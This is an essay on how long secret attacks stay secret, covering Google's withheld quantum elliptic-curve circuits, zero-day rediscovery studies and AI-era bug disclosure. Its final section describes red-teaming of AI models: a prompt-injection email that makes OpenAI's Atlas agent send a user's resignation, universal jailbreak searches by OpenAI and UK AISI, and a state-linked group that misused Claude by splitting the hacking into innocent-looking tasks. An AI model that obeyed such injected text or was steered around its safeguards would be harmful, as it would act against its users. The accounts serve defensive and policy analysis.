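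In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the US intelligence budget, in which the director of national intelligence mentioned investment in "groundbreaking cryptanalytic capabilities". Schneier (2013), in *How Advanced Is the NSA's Cryptanalysis—And Can We Resist It?*, doubted that these would defeat modern ciphers. He thought the NSA very probably had techniques that academics did not, but argued that they were unlikely to be practical:

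- An attacker in 2013 could try every key only if the key was shorter than about 80 bits. Modern ciphers used at least 128 bits, so a secret technique would have to save the equivalent of at least 48.
- The best public attack on DES had saved 17 bits, and Schneier considered that very good. It also needed 70 terabytes of known text, which matches Matsui's attack.
- To read real messages, the NSA would need a technique that worked with far less known text, such as the standard header of a Word document.

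Schneier thought the NSA's real advantage lay in badly designed products, software bugs, weak passwords, insecure computers and companies that handed over keys. The budget only indirectly supports his view that money alone had not bought a decisive mathematical lead. The programme that included the NSA spent about $440 million a year on research and technology, which he thought was probably more than everyone else in the world spent on cryptography research. His argument assumes that a secret technique would improve on public ones by a familiar amount. Differential cryptanalysis gives reason to doubt that assumption, because when academics learned of it, they found that it broke many ciphers they had thought secure.

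Schneier was less confident about public-key encryption, where no theory limits how good an attack could be. He thought the NSA might have a secret technique against elliptic curves in particular and suggested longer keys as a precaution.

### Google's secret quantum circuits

Nobody has shown that the NSA had such a technique, but Google later found one for future quantum computers. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a rule for adding points on a curve. Bitcoin and Ethereum use the curve y² = x³ + 7 and do all arithmetic on remainders after division by a fixed 256-bit prime. A private key is a secret number k, and the public key is the point reached by adding together k copies of a standard point. Ordinary computers have no known practical way to calculate k from the public key. A large quantum computer could do it with Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, and would spend most of its time adding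 points.

Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a better way to add points in a quantum attack on encryption. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that this cut the computing resources the attack needed by about a factor of ten. He intended to publish the details, as he had with similar improvements, but for the first time he met resistance. He put the chance that a quantum computer capable of the attack would exist within years at between 10% and 50%. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not be able to replace their encryption by then.

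Google's researchers compromised by publishing the computing resources the attack would need and keeping the circuits secret. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, March 2026) described two versions of the attack. One needed at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected quantum bit, typically made of hundreds of physical ones, and a Toffoli gate is a basic operation that largely determines how long the attack takes. The fastest earlier design needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and roughly twice as many qubits.

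A machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run the attack in an estimated 18 or 23 minutes, depending on the version. Half of the calculation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do that half in advance and finish within 9 or 12 minutes of seeing the key. Bitcoin takes about 10 minutes on average to record a transaction, which might give a thief time to redirect a payment.

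To back up these figures, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone has a thing with stated properties but does not reveal the thing. They wrote a program to check the circuit for adding points, and proved that it had run successfully on a circuit they kept private:

1. The program reads the secret circuit and uses its contents to generate 9,024 random test inputs. Google's researchers could not choose easy tests, because any change to the circuit would also change the tests.
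2. It runs the circuit on all the inputs and stops if any answer is wrong. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have only about a 1 in 2^131 chance of passing.
3. It counts the qubits and gates and confirms that they are within the announced limits.
4. Separate software turns the record of this run into a short proof, which anyone can check without seeing the circuit.

### The forged proof

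About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that seemed to beat Google's. It described an impossible circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, yet it passed Google's verification. Keegan Ryan, who led the work, explains in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* that he had found errors in the checking program and had not improved the attack.

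The program did not check that each instruction in the secret circuit was valid, so Ryan could use an invalid instruction that made it perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also allowed a gate to use the same qubit as both input and output, which let him reset qubits to zero and save a lot of space. A real quantum gate can't do this, because its effect must be reversible. His circuit actually performed almost six million Toffoli gates, more than twice as many as either of Google's circuits.

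Google fixed the program, and Babbush and colleagues posted a revised version on 15 April. The errors did not affect their scientific claims. But until the fix, someone with no new attack could have produced an equally convincing proof. A zero-knowledge proof is therefore good evidence of a secret attack only if the software behind it is sound.

Ryan also used published papers to work out where Google's improvement probably lay. Most of the work in earlier circuits was a division, and the usual method needed about 512 extra qubits to keep that step reversible. If Google's researchers started from the same method, they must have found a way around that requirement. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), a discussion on a NIST mailing list, Marcel Tiepelt called the results "not so surprising" and guessed that they came from optimisations like those in recent public work.

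### How an outsider matched the circuits

André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, solved the division problem with a method that Google's own researchers had already published. When arithmetic uses remainders, dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse, which is the number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by the original. Euclid's algorithm finds the inverse in two stages. For example, to find the inverse of 3 when working with remainders after division by 11:

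1. Divide 11 by 3, which gives 3 with a remainder of 2. Then divide 3 by 2, which gives 1 with a remainder of 1. Write down the two quotients, 3 and 1.
2. Start again with the numbers 0 and 1, and use the quotients in order. First, 0 − 3 × 1 = −3. Then 1 − 1 × (−3) = 4.
3. The inverse is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

Earlier quantum circuits did both stages together and had to store all the numbers at once. But the second stage needs only the quotients, so a circuit can finish the first stage, keep a compact record of its decisions and replay them in the second. It can also avoid a separate multiplication by starting the second stage with 0 and another number y. In the example, this gives 4y, which is y divided by 3. The real circuits record simpler decisions, such as whether to halve, swap or subtract, but work on the same principle.

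Google's researchers had published this record-and-replay method for a different quantum algorithm. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, dates that paper to October 2025. Gidney says he and his colleagues knew anyone could work out their secret by combining that paper with their others, and did not expect the secret to last the year. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, did this and released his designs and code in full. His circuits use slightly more qubits than Google's and fewer Toffoli gates.

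An open contest, ECDSA.Fail, then improved on both. Participants, most of them working with AI agents, competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026), in *ECDSA.Fail*, report that the best score on 26 July was more than 50% below Google's. The contest task was slightly easier than the one a full attack requires, because it supplied one of the two points as ordinary data. The organisers also built a version for the harder task, and its score was about a third below Google's.

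| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | Withheld in March 2026 |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | Withheld in March 2026 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | Published in June 2026 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | Published in June 2026 |
| ECDSA.Fail, version for a full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million | Published in September 2026 |

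The AI agents did not rediscover Google's central idea. According to Long and colleagues, record-and-replay circuits appeared in the contest only after Schrottenloher published his. He published within days of the contest's start on 30 May, so the agents had little time to find the idea themselves. Once they had it, they refined it very quickly.

Google's lead lasted about a year, from Gidney's discovery to Schrottenloher's paper. For roughly nine months almost nobody knew the secret existed, and after the announcement it lasted only 63 days. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, says it lasted "only a few days", but the dates of the two papers rule that out.) When the announcement came, the record-and-replay method had been public for about five months and nobody had published a way to use it against elliptic curves, which suggests that the announcement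 sped up the rediscovery. However, Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem and had recently helped design another low-qubit attack on elliptic curves, so he might have found the circuits soon anyway.

### The argument over withholding

Gidney now thinks that Google should have published the circuits. Besides the hints in his team's earlier papers, he gives three reasons why a zero-knowledge proof is a poor way to protect an attack. First, announcing a secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks publicity could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. Google's paper led directly to the ECDSA.Fail contest. Second, people find a problem easier when they know it has a solution. Third, criminals and governments learn from a proof whom to threaten if they want the details.

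The first two reasons apply only to a secret that its holder announces. An intelligence agency that says nothing does not attract competitors or assure them that a solution exists, so 63 days is a poor guide to how long its secrets would last. The year from Gidney's discovery to open publication is a better guide, although the announcement probably shortened that interval too.

Scott Aaronson, in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, had also predicted that other groups might soon find the circuits once they knew the circuits existed. A reader of his blog recalled a case from 2017, when someone announced an attack on an ordinary encryption scheme but held back the details, and another researcher worked them out within a week. Google's decision reminded Aaronson of the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction needed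 and did not publish the answer. The security experts he most respected rejected the comparison. They told him their field had decades of experience with such decisions and had learned to publish.

Babbush and colleagues based their case for withholding details on experience with software flaws. Researchers who find a flaw usually give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish, often a few months, and may wait longer if the flaw is hard to fix. Replacing the encryption in a cryptocurrency is very hard because its users must agree on the change. Some coins cannot be moved to safer encryption because their owners have lost the keys. About 1.7 million bitcoins sit in an old type of address that exposes the public key. Babbush and colleagues also argued that defenders will put off the change unless they know how few resources an attack now needs, but that they do not need instructions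 for carrying it out. They published a proof because unsupported claims could also damage confidence in a currency.

This case depends on the secret lasting until someone can use it. According to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, Google's current processor has 105 physical qubits, and the attack would need nearly 500,000. Google was working towards replacing its own vulnerable encryption by 2029, so the circuits would have had to stay secret for about three years to last until then. The secret would have lasted longer if every capable researcher had agreed to withhold such work, and Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, urged other teams to follow Google's example. But Schrottenloher chose to make his work fully reproducible, which alone was enough to end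 the secret.

Trail of Bits points out that withholding technical details also makes it harder for other researchers to build on a result and deprives defenders of information they use. Ryan found the errors in Google's checking program only because Google had published its code with good instructions.

### Unpublished findings at AI companies

More recent discoveries may be staying secret for longer. In November 2026 rumours spread that AI companies were holding back attacks on encryption. One of these attacks was a quantum algorithm that Anthropic's AI had found. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the algorithm weakens some of the main schemes that organisations had adopted for protection against quantum computers. It is too slow to be practical even on a large quantum computer, although later improvements could change that.

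Part of this secret, the paper's title, leaked before Anthropic's announcement. Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers the company had briefed, posted a hash of the title so that he could later prove he had known it. Another person used AI models to generate plausible titles until one produced the same hash. A hash protects a secret only if nobody can guess the secret, and a title made of standard technical terms is much easier to guess than a circuit with millions of operations.

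Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished advances at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the quantum algorithm, led the NSA to urge organisations to replace vulnerable encryption. The agency may already have known of these methods, but it issued its warning only after the companies came forward, so they may have been ahead of it.

Outsiders don't yet know how long these leads will last or exactly what they cover. In a later post, *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stopped this research at the request of the US government, partly because officials feared that China could steal the results. The pause could lengthen any existing lead, because the companies best placed to repeat one another's discoveries have stopped looking for them.

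## How often software flaws kept secret are found again

Too few cryptographic leads have reliable dates to show how long a secret usually lasts. Ordinary software offers far more cases. Many people search the same programs for flaws, some to exploit them in secret and others to report them. Researchers can count how often two parties find the same flaw, which they call rediscovery or a collision (unrelated to the hash collisions behind the Flame attack).

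When a US government agency finds a zero-day, officials decide whether to keep it secret for spying and police work or tell the software's maker, who can then fix it. Keeping it secret is riskier if a criminal or a foreign agency is likely to find the same flaw. In 2017, two research teams published estimates of how often secret flaws are found again, and one team's headline figure was more than twice the other's.

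### A private stockpile of exploits

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied the files of a private group that finds zero-days and writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. They call the group BUSBY to protect its identity. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products. The data covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 but left out another 20 to 30 that were too sensitive to share.

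Three analysts recorded when the group had found each flaw and then searched databases, mailing lists and the web for any public description of it. They counted a flaw as public even if the person who described it had taken it for an ordinary bug. By 2016:

- Outsiders had made 75 of the 207 public.
- The group had published eight itself, in some cases because it expected someone else to find them soon.
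- 79 were still secret, including 13 in products that nobody maintained any longer.
- Programmers had removed 21 while rewriting code, apparently without noticing that they were security flaws.
- The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

Ablon and Bogart say that about 40% of the flaws became public over the 14 years, or 36% excluding the eight that the group published.

They also wanted to know how long a flaw stays secret. As with the leads in cryptography, averaging only the secrets that had ended would give too short a time. Ablon and Bogart dealt with this by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They had suitable records for 127 exploits, and followed them by age:

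1. All 127 entered their first year. Outsiders made 26 public during that year, and five more dropped out of the count because the data ended before they were a year old. If those five count as present for half the year, 26 out of 124.5 became public, or 20.9%. The other 79.1% stayed secret.
2. The remaining 96 entered their second year. Ten became public and seven dropped out, so 10 out of 92.5 became public and 89.2% stayed secret. The chance of lasting two years was therefore 79.1% × 89.2%, or about 71%.
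3. The same calculation for each later year brings the chance down to 50% after five years.

A quarter of the exploits became public within 1.51 years, and three-quarters within 9.53 years. The second figure is much less certain because only three exploits were still under observation at the start of their tenth year.

Ablon and Bogart estimated the exploits' average life at 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8. Some exploits were still secret, so they had to assume what would happen to those. They used a model in which the risk of becoming public stays constant, and estimated that risk from the data at 0.145 per year. Under that model, the average life is 1 divided by the yearly risk.

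They looked for features that might predict a long or short life, such as the type of flaw, the operating system and whether the source code was public. None had a statistically significant effect, but most categories had too few cases to rule one out.

### Why 5.7% a year does not mean 6.9 years

Ablon and Bogart's best-known result is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. This figure can't be derived from the average life, or the average life from it. With a constant risk of 0.145 per year, which gives an average life of 6.9 years, the share that becomes public within a year is 1 − e^(−0.145), or 13.5%. If 5.7% became public every year, the average life would be about 17 years.

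The two results differ because they describe different groups of exploits. For the 5.7%, Ablon and Bogart calculated the share of the whole stockpile that became public each year, removing those exploits before the next year's calculation. Unlike the survival analysis, this calculation included flaws in abandoned products and flaws of uncertain status. It also mixed old exploits with new ones, and the new ones were more likely to become public.

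Suppose a stockpile contains 100 exploits: 10 new ones, 40 older ones, and 50 that are for abandoned products or have an uncertain status. If two of the new exploits and four of the older ones become public in a year, the stockpile has lost 6% of its exploits overall but 20% of its new ones.

The 5.7% is also a median, the middle value of the yearly shares, so a few very bad years would barely affect it. This matters even more over shorter periods. The median was 0.87% for 90 days and zero for 30 days, because nothing became public in many of the 30-day periods, but a holder can't conclude from the zero that a secret is completely safe for a month.

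The first-year figure of about 21% is therefore more relevant to someone who has just found a flaw. Even if none of the 80 exploits outside the survival analysis became public in their first year, the figure would still be 13% (26 of 207).

### Duplicate reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often two different parties reported the same flaw to the software's maker, using public and company records rather than a secret stockpile. Most of the flaws were of high or critical severity, but the sample from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, also included medium-severity flaws.

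| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws reported more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These numbers come from a version revised in October 2017. In the first version, published that July, Herr and colleagues relied on the duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates were not rediscoveries. Sometimes Google's automatic testing system, ClusterFuzz, had filed the same flaw twice, and sometimes one person had sent several reports.

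For the revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted only those that came from different parties, including flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider. They applied the same rule to Firefox, and the rates for both browsers fell by about three percentage points (from 17.1% to 14% for Firefox). They also removed a thought experiment that applied their rates to an estimate of the NSA's stockpile, because no public research shows how the flaws governments keep differ from others.

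More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first report, and only ten of Chrome's 195 took longer than six months.

The rates are probably too low, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a fix is available, and software makers do not record every duplicate report. In 2014 a Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL for about two years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records credit only the Google researcher, so even this famous rediscovery is not counted in the 3.5%.

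Less serious flaws may also be easier to find twice. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of the most serious flaws reported to it had duplicates, compared with 28.1% at the next level down.

### Why the two studies differ

The Harvard researchers could usually observe a flaw only from the first report until a fix came out, which may be as little as seven days for some open-source projects. The flaws in the RAND data stayed unfixed for years, so outsiders had much longer to find them. The Harvard rates therefore understate how often people would find a flaw that nobody was fixing.

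Other differences push the Harvard rates up. Many people search Chrome and Android for flaws, often for rewards and with similar tools, and the Harvard count includes every case in which any two of them found the same flaw. RAND compared the flaws one skilled group found with all those that became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private developers may look for different flaws or use different methods from people who report what they find. For example, automated testing often finds different flaws than an expert reading code does.

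Herr and colleagues particularly disputed the RAND figure of less than 1% within 90 days. In their own data, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws had been found again after three months. But the RAND figure is a median for a whole stockpile, so it is a poor guide to new finds. The first-year figure for new exploits in the RAND data, about 21%, is close to the rate for Android. The match may be a coincidence, since the two studies measured different things, but it suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how RAND summarised its data.

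### Rediscovery by other secret holders

Neither study can detect rediscovery by a spy agency or criminal group that tells nobody. Clary (2017) points out in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that critics of government stockpiles worry most about this kind. He thought the RAND figures could overstate the risk, because American agencies and their rivals have different needs and may search in different places. A rival could also steal a secret flaw, which neither study counts as rediscovery.

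Ablon and Bogart used the overlap between BUSBY's flaws and publicly known ones as a rough guide to the overlap between two secret holders, and called this a weak assumption. Two private groups might overlap more, because they want the same kinds of flaws and use similar methods, or less, because a group that already has a few exploits for a product often stops looking for more. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that others found its flaws less than once a year, but presumably the team did not know about finders who kept quiet.

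A little direct evidence comes from NSA hacking tools that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked. The tools exploited five serious flaws. According to Herr and colleagues, someone had already discovered one of the five in use, and a patch was available. That is a rate of 20%, but nobody outside the agency knows how typical those five were of its stockpile.

### Duplicate reports since AI began finding flaws

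By spring 2026, many people were using large language models, the AI behind chatbots, to search open-source software for flaws. In Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, longtime Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau says the security list for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was getting two or three reports a week two years earlier. By March 2026 it was getting five to ten a day, and most of them were correct. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Torvalds, who leads the project, complaining of "enormous duplication" because different people were finding the same flaws.

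These duplicates call into question the usual practice of embargoing a flaw, which means keeping it secret for an agreed period while maintainers prepare a fix. In April, Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security fixes for the cloud software OpenStack, raised the problem in a public mailing list discussion called *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026). He was tempted to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that an LLM had found, and to stop embargoing such flaws. Bachmeyer (2026) agreed, arguing that an LLM will probably give similar answers to similar questions, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as already public.

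Several maintainers have described the same flaw being reported more than once. Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, had seen independent groups do this during an embargo. Greg KH (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer, said duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it took to merge a fix. Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were reported more than once. Invalid reports did not seem to repeat one another.

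Samba's rate is more than twice the Harvard average, but it is one developer's impression of one project. Part of the rise could come from more people searching the same code, which will produce more duplicates even if their tools have little in common. The reports also come from people willing to share what they find, so they are weaker evidence about a private group that looks for flaws public AI models miss. The flaws such a group finds may stay secret for as long as they did before.

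### The dispute over embargoes

Tarreau (2026) argued that embargoes now make users less safe, because users remain exposed to anyone lucky enough to find the same flaw while maintainers wait. He did not think the cost of the best models would protect users, because a determined attacker could find the flaw more slowly by running a small model several times. He had already begun to release fixes promptly and leave unnecessary details out of the public notes.

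The harm from waiting depends on who finds the flaw second, which maintainers don't know in advance. A contributor to the same discussion observed that another well-meaning researcher will send a duplicate report, while an attacker will start using the flaw during the embargo.

Stanley also had practical reasons to work in public. OpenStack allowed embargoes of up to 90 days, but so many reports were arriving that people were revealing details by accident. Many OpenStack developers relied on online LLM services to write fixes, which could expose a secret flaw to the company running the service. Working in public would also let more people help.

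Some of Stanley's colleagues defended embargoes. They told him that LLM services were slow and expensive, so one person finding a flaw with an LLM did not mean that everyone else could easily find it too. They also thought it took about six months for new information from users to reach a public model, much longer than OpenStack's embargoes. Such a delay addresses the worry that a model will learn a secret from one user and reveal it to another, but it does not address Bachmeyer's point, because two people can find the same flaw with a model that has never seen it.

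Bagnall gave a different reason for coordination. An LLM can help an attacker work out how to exploit a flaw by studying its fix, so releasing the fix may endanger anyone who has not installed it. This makes it more important for everyone to get the fix at the same time, even if the flaw is no longer much of a secret.

ROI AI (2026), a company that had sent OpenStack about a dozen reports, thought people were exaggerating the number of duplicates. It said OpenStack had not called any of the company's reports duplicates. It also objected when OpenStack made one of the company's serious findings public, and said it would not have reported the flaw if it had known this would happen. The company has a commercial interest in the matter, but its reaction suggests that some finders may keep flaws to themselves if they expect maintainers to publish them immediately.

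The Linux maintainers chose a compromise in which anyone who finds a flaw with AI must treat it as public but must not publish the code or instructions that trigger it. Tarreau proposed this rule on 8 May in *Documentation* (Tarreau, 2026), and it now appears in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*. The rule treats these flaws as public because, in the security team's experience, several researchers find them at once, often on the same day. For flaws that are still secret, the maintainers may delay a finished fix by up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Coopersmith (2026), who works at Oracle, said the maintainers of several widely used internet address servers seemed to share the view that embargoes on AI-found flaws had little point.

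Stanley himself did not abandon embargoes. He said he would keep reminding his colleagues to use them only when necessary. (Embargoes on attacks against AI models raise further problems, because a developer may have no complete fix to release.)

### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Duplicates can also help researchers estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, using capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a fifth of the fish in a later catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the lake's fish.

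The same reasoning works for flaws. Suppose two teams search a program independently. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, of which 12 are on both lists:

1. The first team found 12 of the second team's 30 flaws, or 40%.
2. If the second team's flaws are a fair sample of all the flaws, the first team found about 40% of the total.
3. The first team found 40 flaws, so the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. This is the same as 40 × 30 ÷ 12.
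4. Together the teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

If the first list is public and the second is private, the calculation also gives the hidden share. The public list has 40 of the estimated 100 flaws, so the hidden share is 60%. The private list gives the same figure, because 18 of its 30 flaws are missing from the public one. Someone who could see a fair sample of a holder's secrets could therefore estimate the hidden share just by checking how many were already public.

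The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. The estimated total would be 133 if the teams had 9 flaws in common instead of 12, and 75 if they had 16. The teams also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw, and Herr and colleagues found that this could depend on the judgment of whoever was handling the reports.

A more serious problem arises when the teams think alike. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, 50 easy to find and 50 hard. The first team finds 36 easy ones and four hard ones, and the second finds 27 easy ones and three hard ones. The first team has found 72% of the easy flaws, so 19 or 20 of the second team's 27 will be on both lists. The hard flaws will probably add at most one more match.

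If the teams again find 40 and 30 flaws but have 20 in common, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. Together they have found 50 different flaws, so only ten seem to remain, when 50 actually do. The estimate is too low because both teams mostly found the easy flaws, and the large overlap makes their search look more thorough than it was.

Ablon and Bogart also note that even deeply buried flaws can have a high rediscovery rate if researchers use the same techniques. The estimate can also be too high if one team reads code by hand while the other runs automated tests, because teams searching for different things may find few of the same flaws.

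Two teams that use the same LLM are especially likely to underestimate the total number of flaws. If 24 of the second team's 30 flaws were also on the first team's list, the estimated total would be 50, with only four left to find. The program could still have hundreds of flaws that the model cannot recognise, and comparing the two lists would not reveal them.

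## What is known about unpublished attacks on AI models

No one who holds unpublished attacks on AI models has released a complete list, so outsiders can't compare private attacks with published ones and depend mostly on what the holders choose to disclose. Developers and government testers have disclosed a fair amount, but they usually report how well an attack worked without explaining how to carry it out. Criminals' attacks become known when a developer catches someone using one. Intelligence agencies have disclosed almost nothing.

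### Attacks that developers find in their own models

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it had found new ways to attack the agent in ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser. The agent can read pages and email, click and type for the user, which makes it an obvious target for prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained a language model to hijack the agent, and the model produced strategies that OpenAI had not seen in its human testing or in outside reports.

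The automated attacker drafted an injection, used a simulator to see how the agent would respond, and revised the draft several times. In one demonstration, it planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's resignation to their chief executive instead.

OpenAI expected to stay ahead of outside attackers partly because its own attacker could see why an attempt had failed by reading the agent's reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that the company does not show to users. OpenAI also knew how its defences worked and had a great deal of computing power for the search. The designers of DES had a smaller advantage of this kind, because outsiders could study the complete cipher.

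OpenAI's announcement does not prove that nobody else had the strategies, because a criminal group that had found them would not have reported them. OpenAI published only one example, so outsiders can't tell whether it had discovered new techniques or new variations on old ones. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had trained a new version of the agent to resist the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. After that, knowing the strategies probably gave little advantage against Atlas, but they may still have worked on other companies' agents.

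OpenAI ran a much larger search for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in mid-2026. In the system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years, for an automated search for universal jailbreaks.

The company tested the best jailbreak it found on CyberGym, a set of computer security tasks:

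- With the blocking systems switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The jailbreak therefore cost the model almost none of its ability.
- With the blocking systems on, an attacker using the jailbreak could at first solve 10.0% of the tasks.
- After OpenAI added further safeguards, the figure fell to zero.

OpenAI therefore had a powerful private jailbreak for a while and used it to fix the weakness before launch. The figure of zero applies only to that jailbreak. The company thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

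OpenAI also keeps old jailbreaks and tries them on new models. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, mentions tests against jailbreaks from earlier periods and new searches with OpenAI's latest automated attackers. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only refusals by the models themselves, and separate filters may have stopped many of the requests they did not refuse.

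For both models, OpenAI wrote a longer internal report on its safeguards and published a summary, explaining that the full version contains information attackers might find useful. Outsiders can therefore see how the defences scored but cannot examine most of the attacks used to test them.

A developer with large resources may still have few working attacks on its newest model. SC Media reports that before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a private programme that paid for jailbreaks received 2,000 submissions, none of which worked. The testing company 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to get an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to produce ransomware when fitted with Fable's safeguards, and failed. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, took five days to get the same model with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, although Anthropic says this was with an earlier version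 of the safeguards.

### What government testers have found

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, UK AISI says it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

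The institute also measured how long its experts took to break two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

The difference in method matters more than the difference in time for estimating a lead. The expert broke the first system by looking up and using a publicly known weakness, but had to invent a new universal jailbreak to break the second. Someone who could only copy published attacks might have failed against the second system. So on at least one well-defended system, private knowledge had begun to give attackers something that a quick search of public sources did not.

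That advantage may not extend far beyond biology. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that FAR.AI published, Davies of UK AISI says one model took about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes on other kinds of harmful request. UK AISI also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Resistance depended on how much work the developer had put into the model's defences, so a secret jailbreak is most useful in the few areas where developers have worked hardest.

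In February 2026, UK AISI published a paper on an automated attack that two companies confirmed was the first of its kind they knew of. The institute also developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

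UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and after each round OpenAI fixed what the institute had found. The institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. OpenAI says it worked on fixes for all the specific jailbreaks by launch, but the institute expected more testing to find similar ones. If the institute is right, OpenAI blocked those jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

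An ordinary attacker would probably have needed longer. OpenAI gave UK AISI the exact wording of its safety policies and let it read the reasoning of the AI monitor that checks the model's answers. The institute also saw immediately how the filters had classified each attempt. Four private testing organisations had similar access for more than a month. Such testers usually work under confidentiality agreements. These results show that weaknesses exist and that a well-informed attacker can find them quickly, but not that anyone without this access has found them. A spy who stole the same information from OpenAI could presumably work about as fast.

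Fable 5's safeguards withstood attack for longer. The American government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking them before launch. On 12 June, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that none of these testers had found a universal jailbreak. It still knew of none at the end of the month. Perhaps nobody had one, but a hostile government that did would have had every reason to keep it secret.

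### Attacks that criminals and states have used

Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, so developers catch some attacks in use. The attacks in their 2025 threat reports were mostly familiar. In January 2025, Google's threat intelligence team said that people misusing Gemini, some of them working for governments, had tried simple rewording and publicly available jailbreak prompts without success. The team also said it had seen no original or persistent prompt-based attacks on the models.

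In November 2025 Anthropic described a more serious case, in which a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group pretended to be doing legitimate security testing and hid its purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks. Published research had already described both deceptions. The attack was new in how much of the hacking the group left to the AI, and the group apparently did not need a secret jailbreak.

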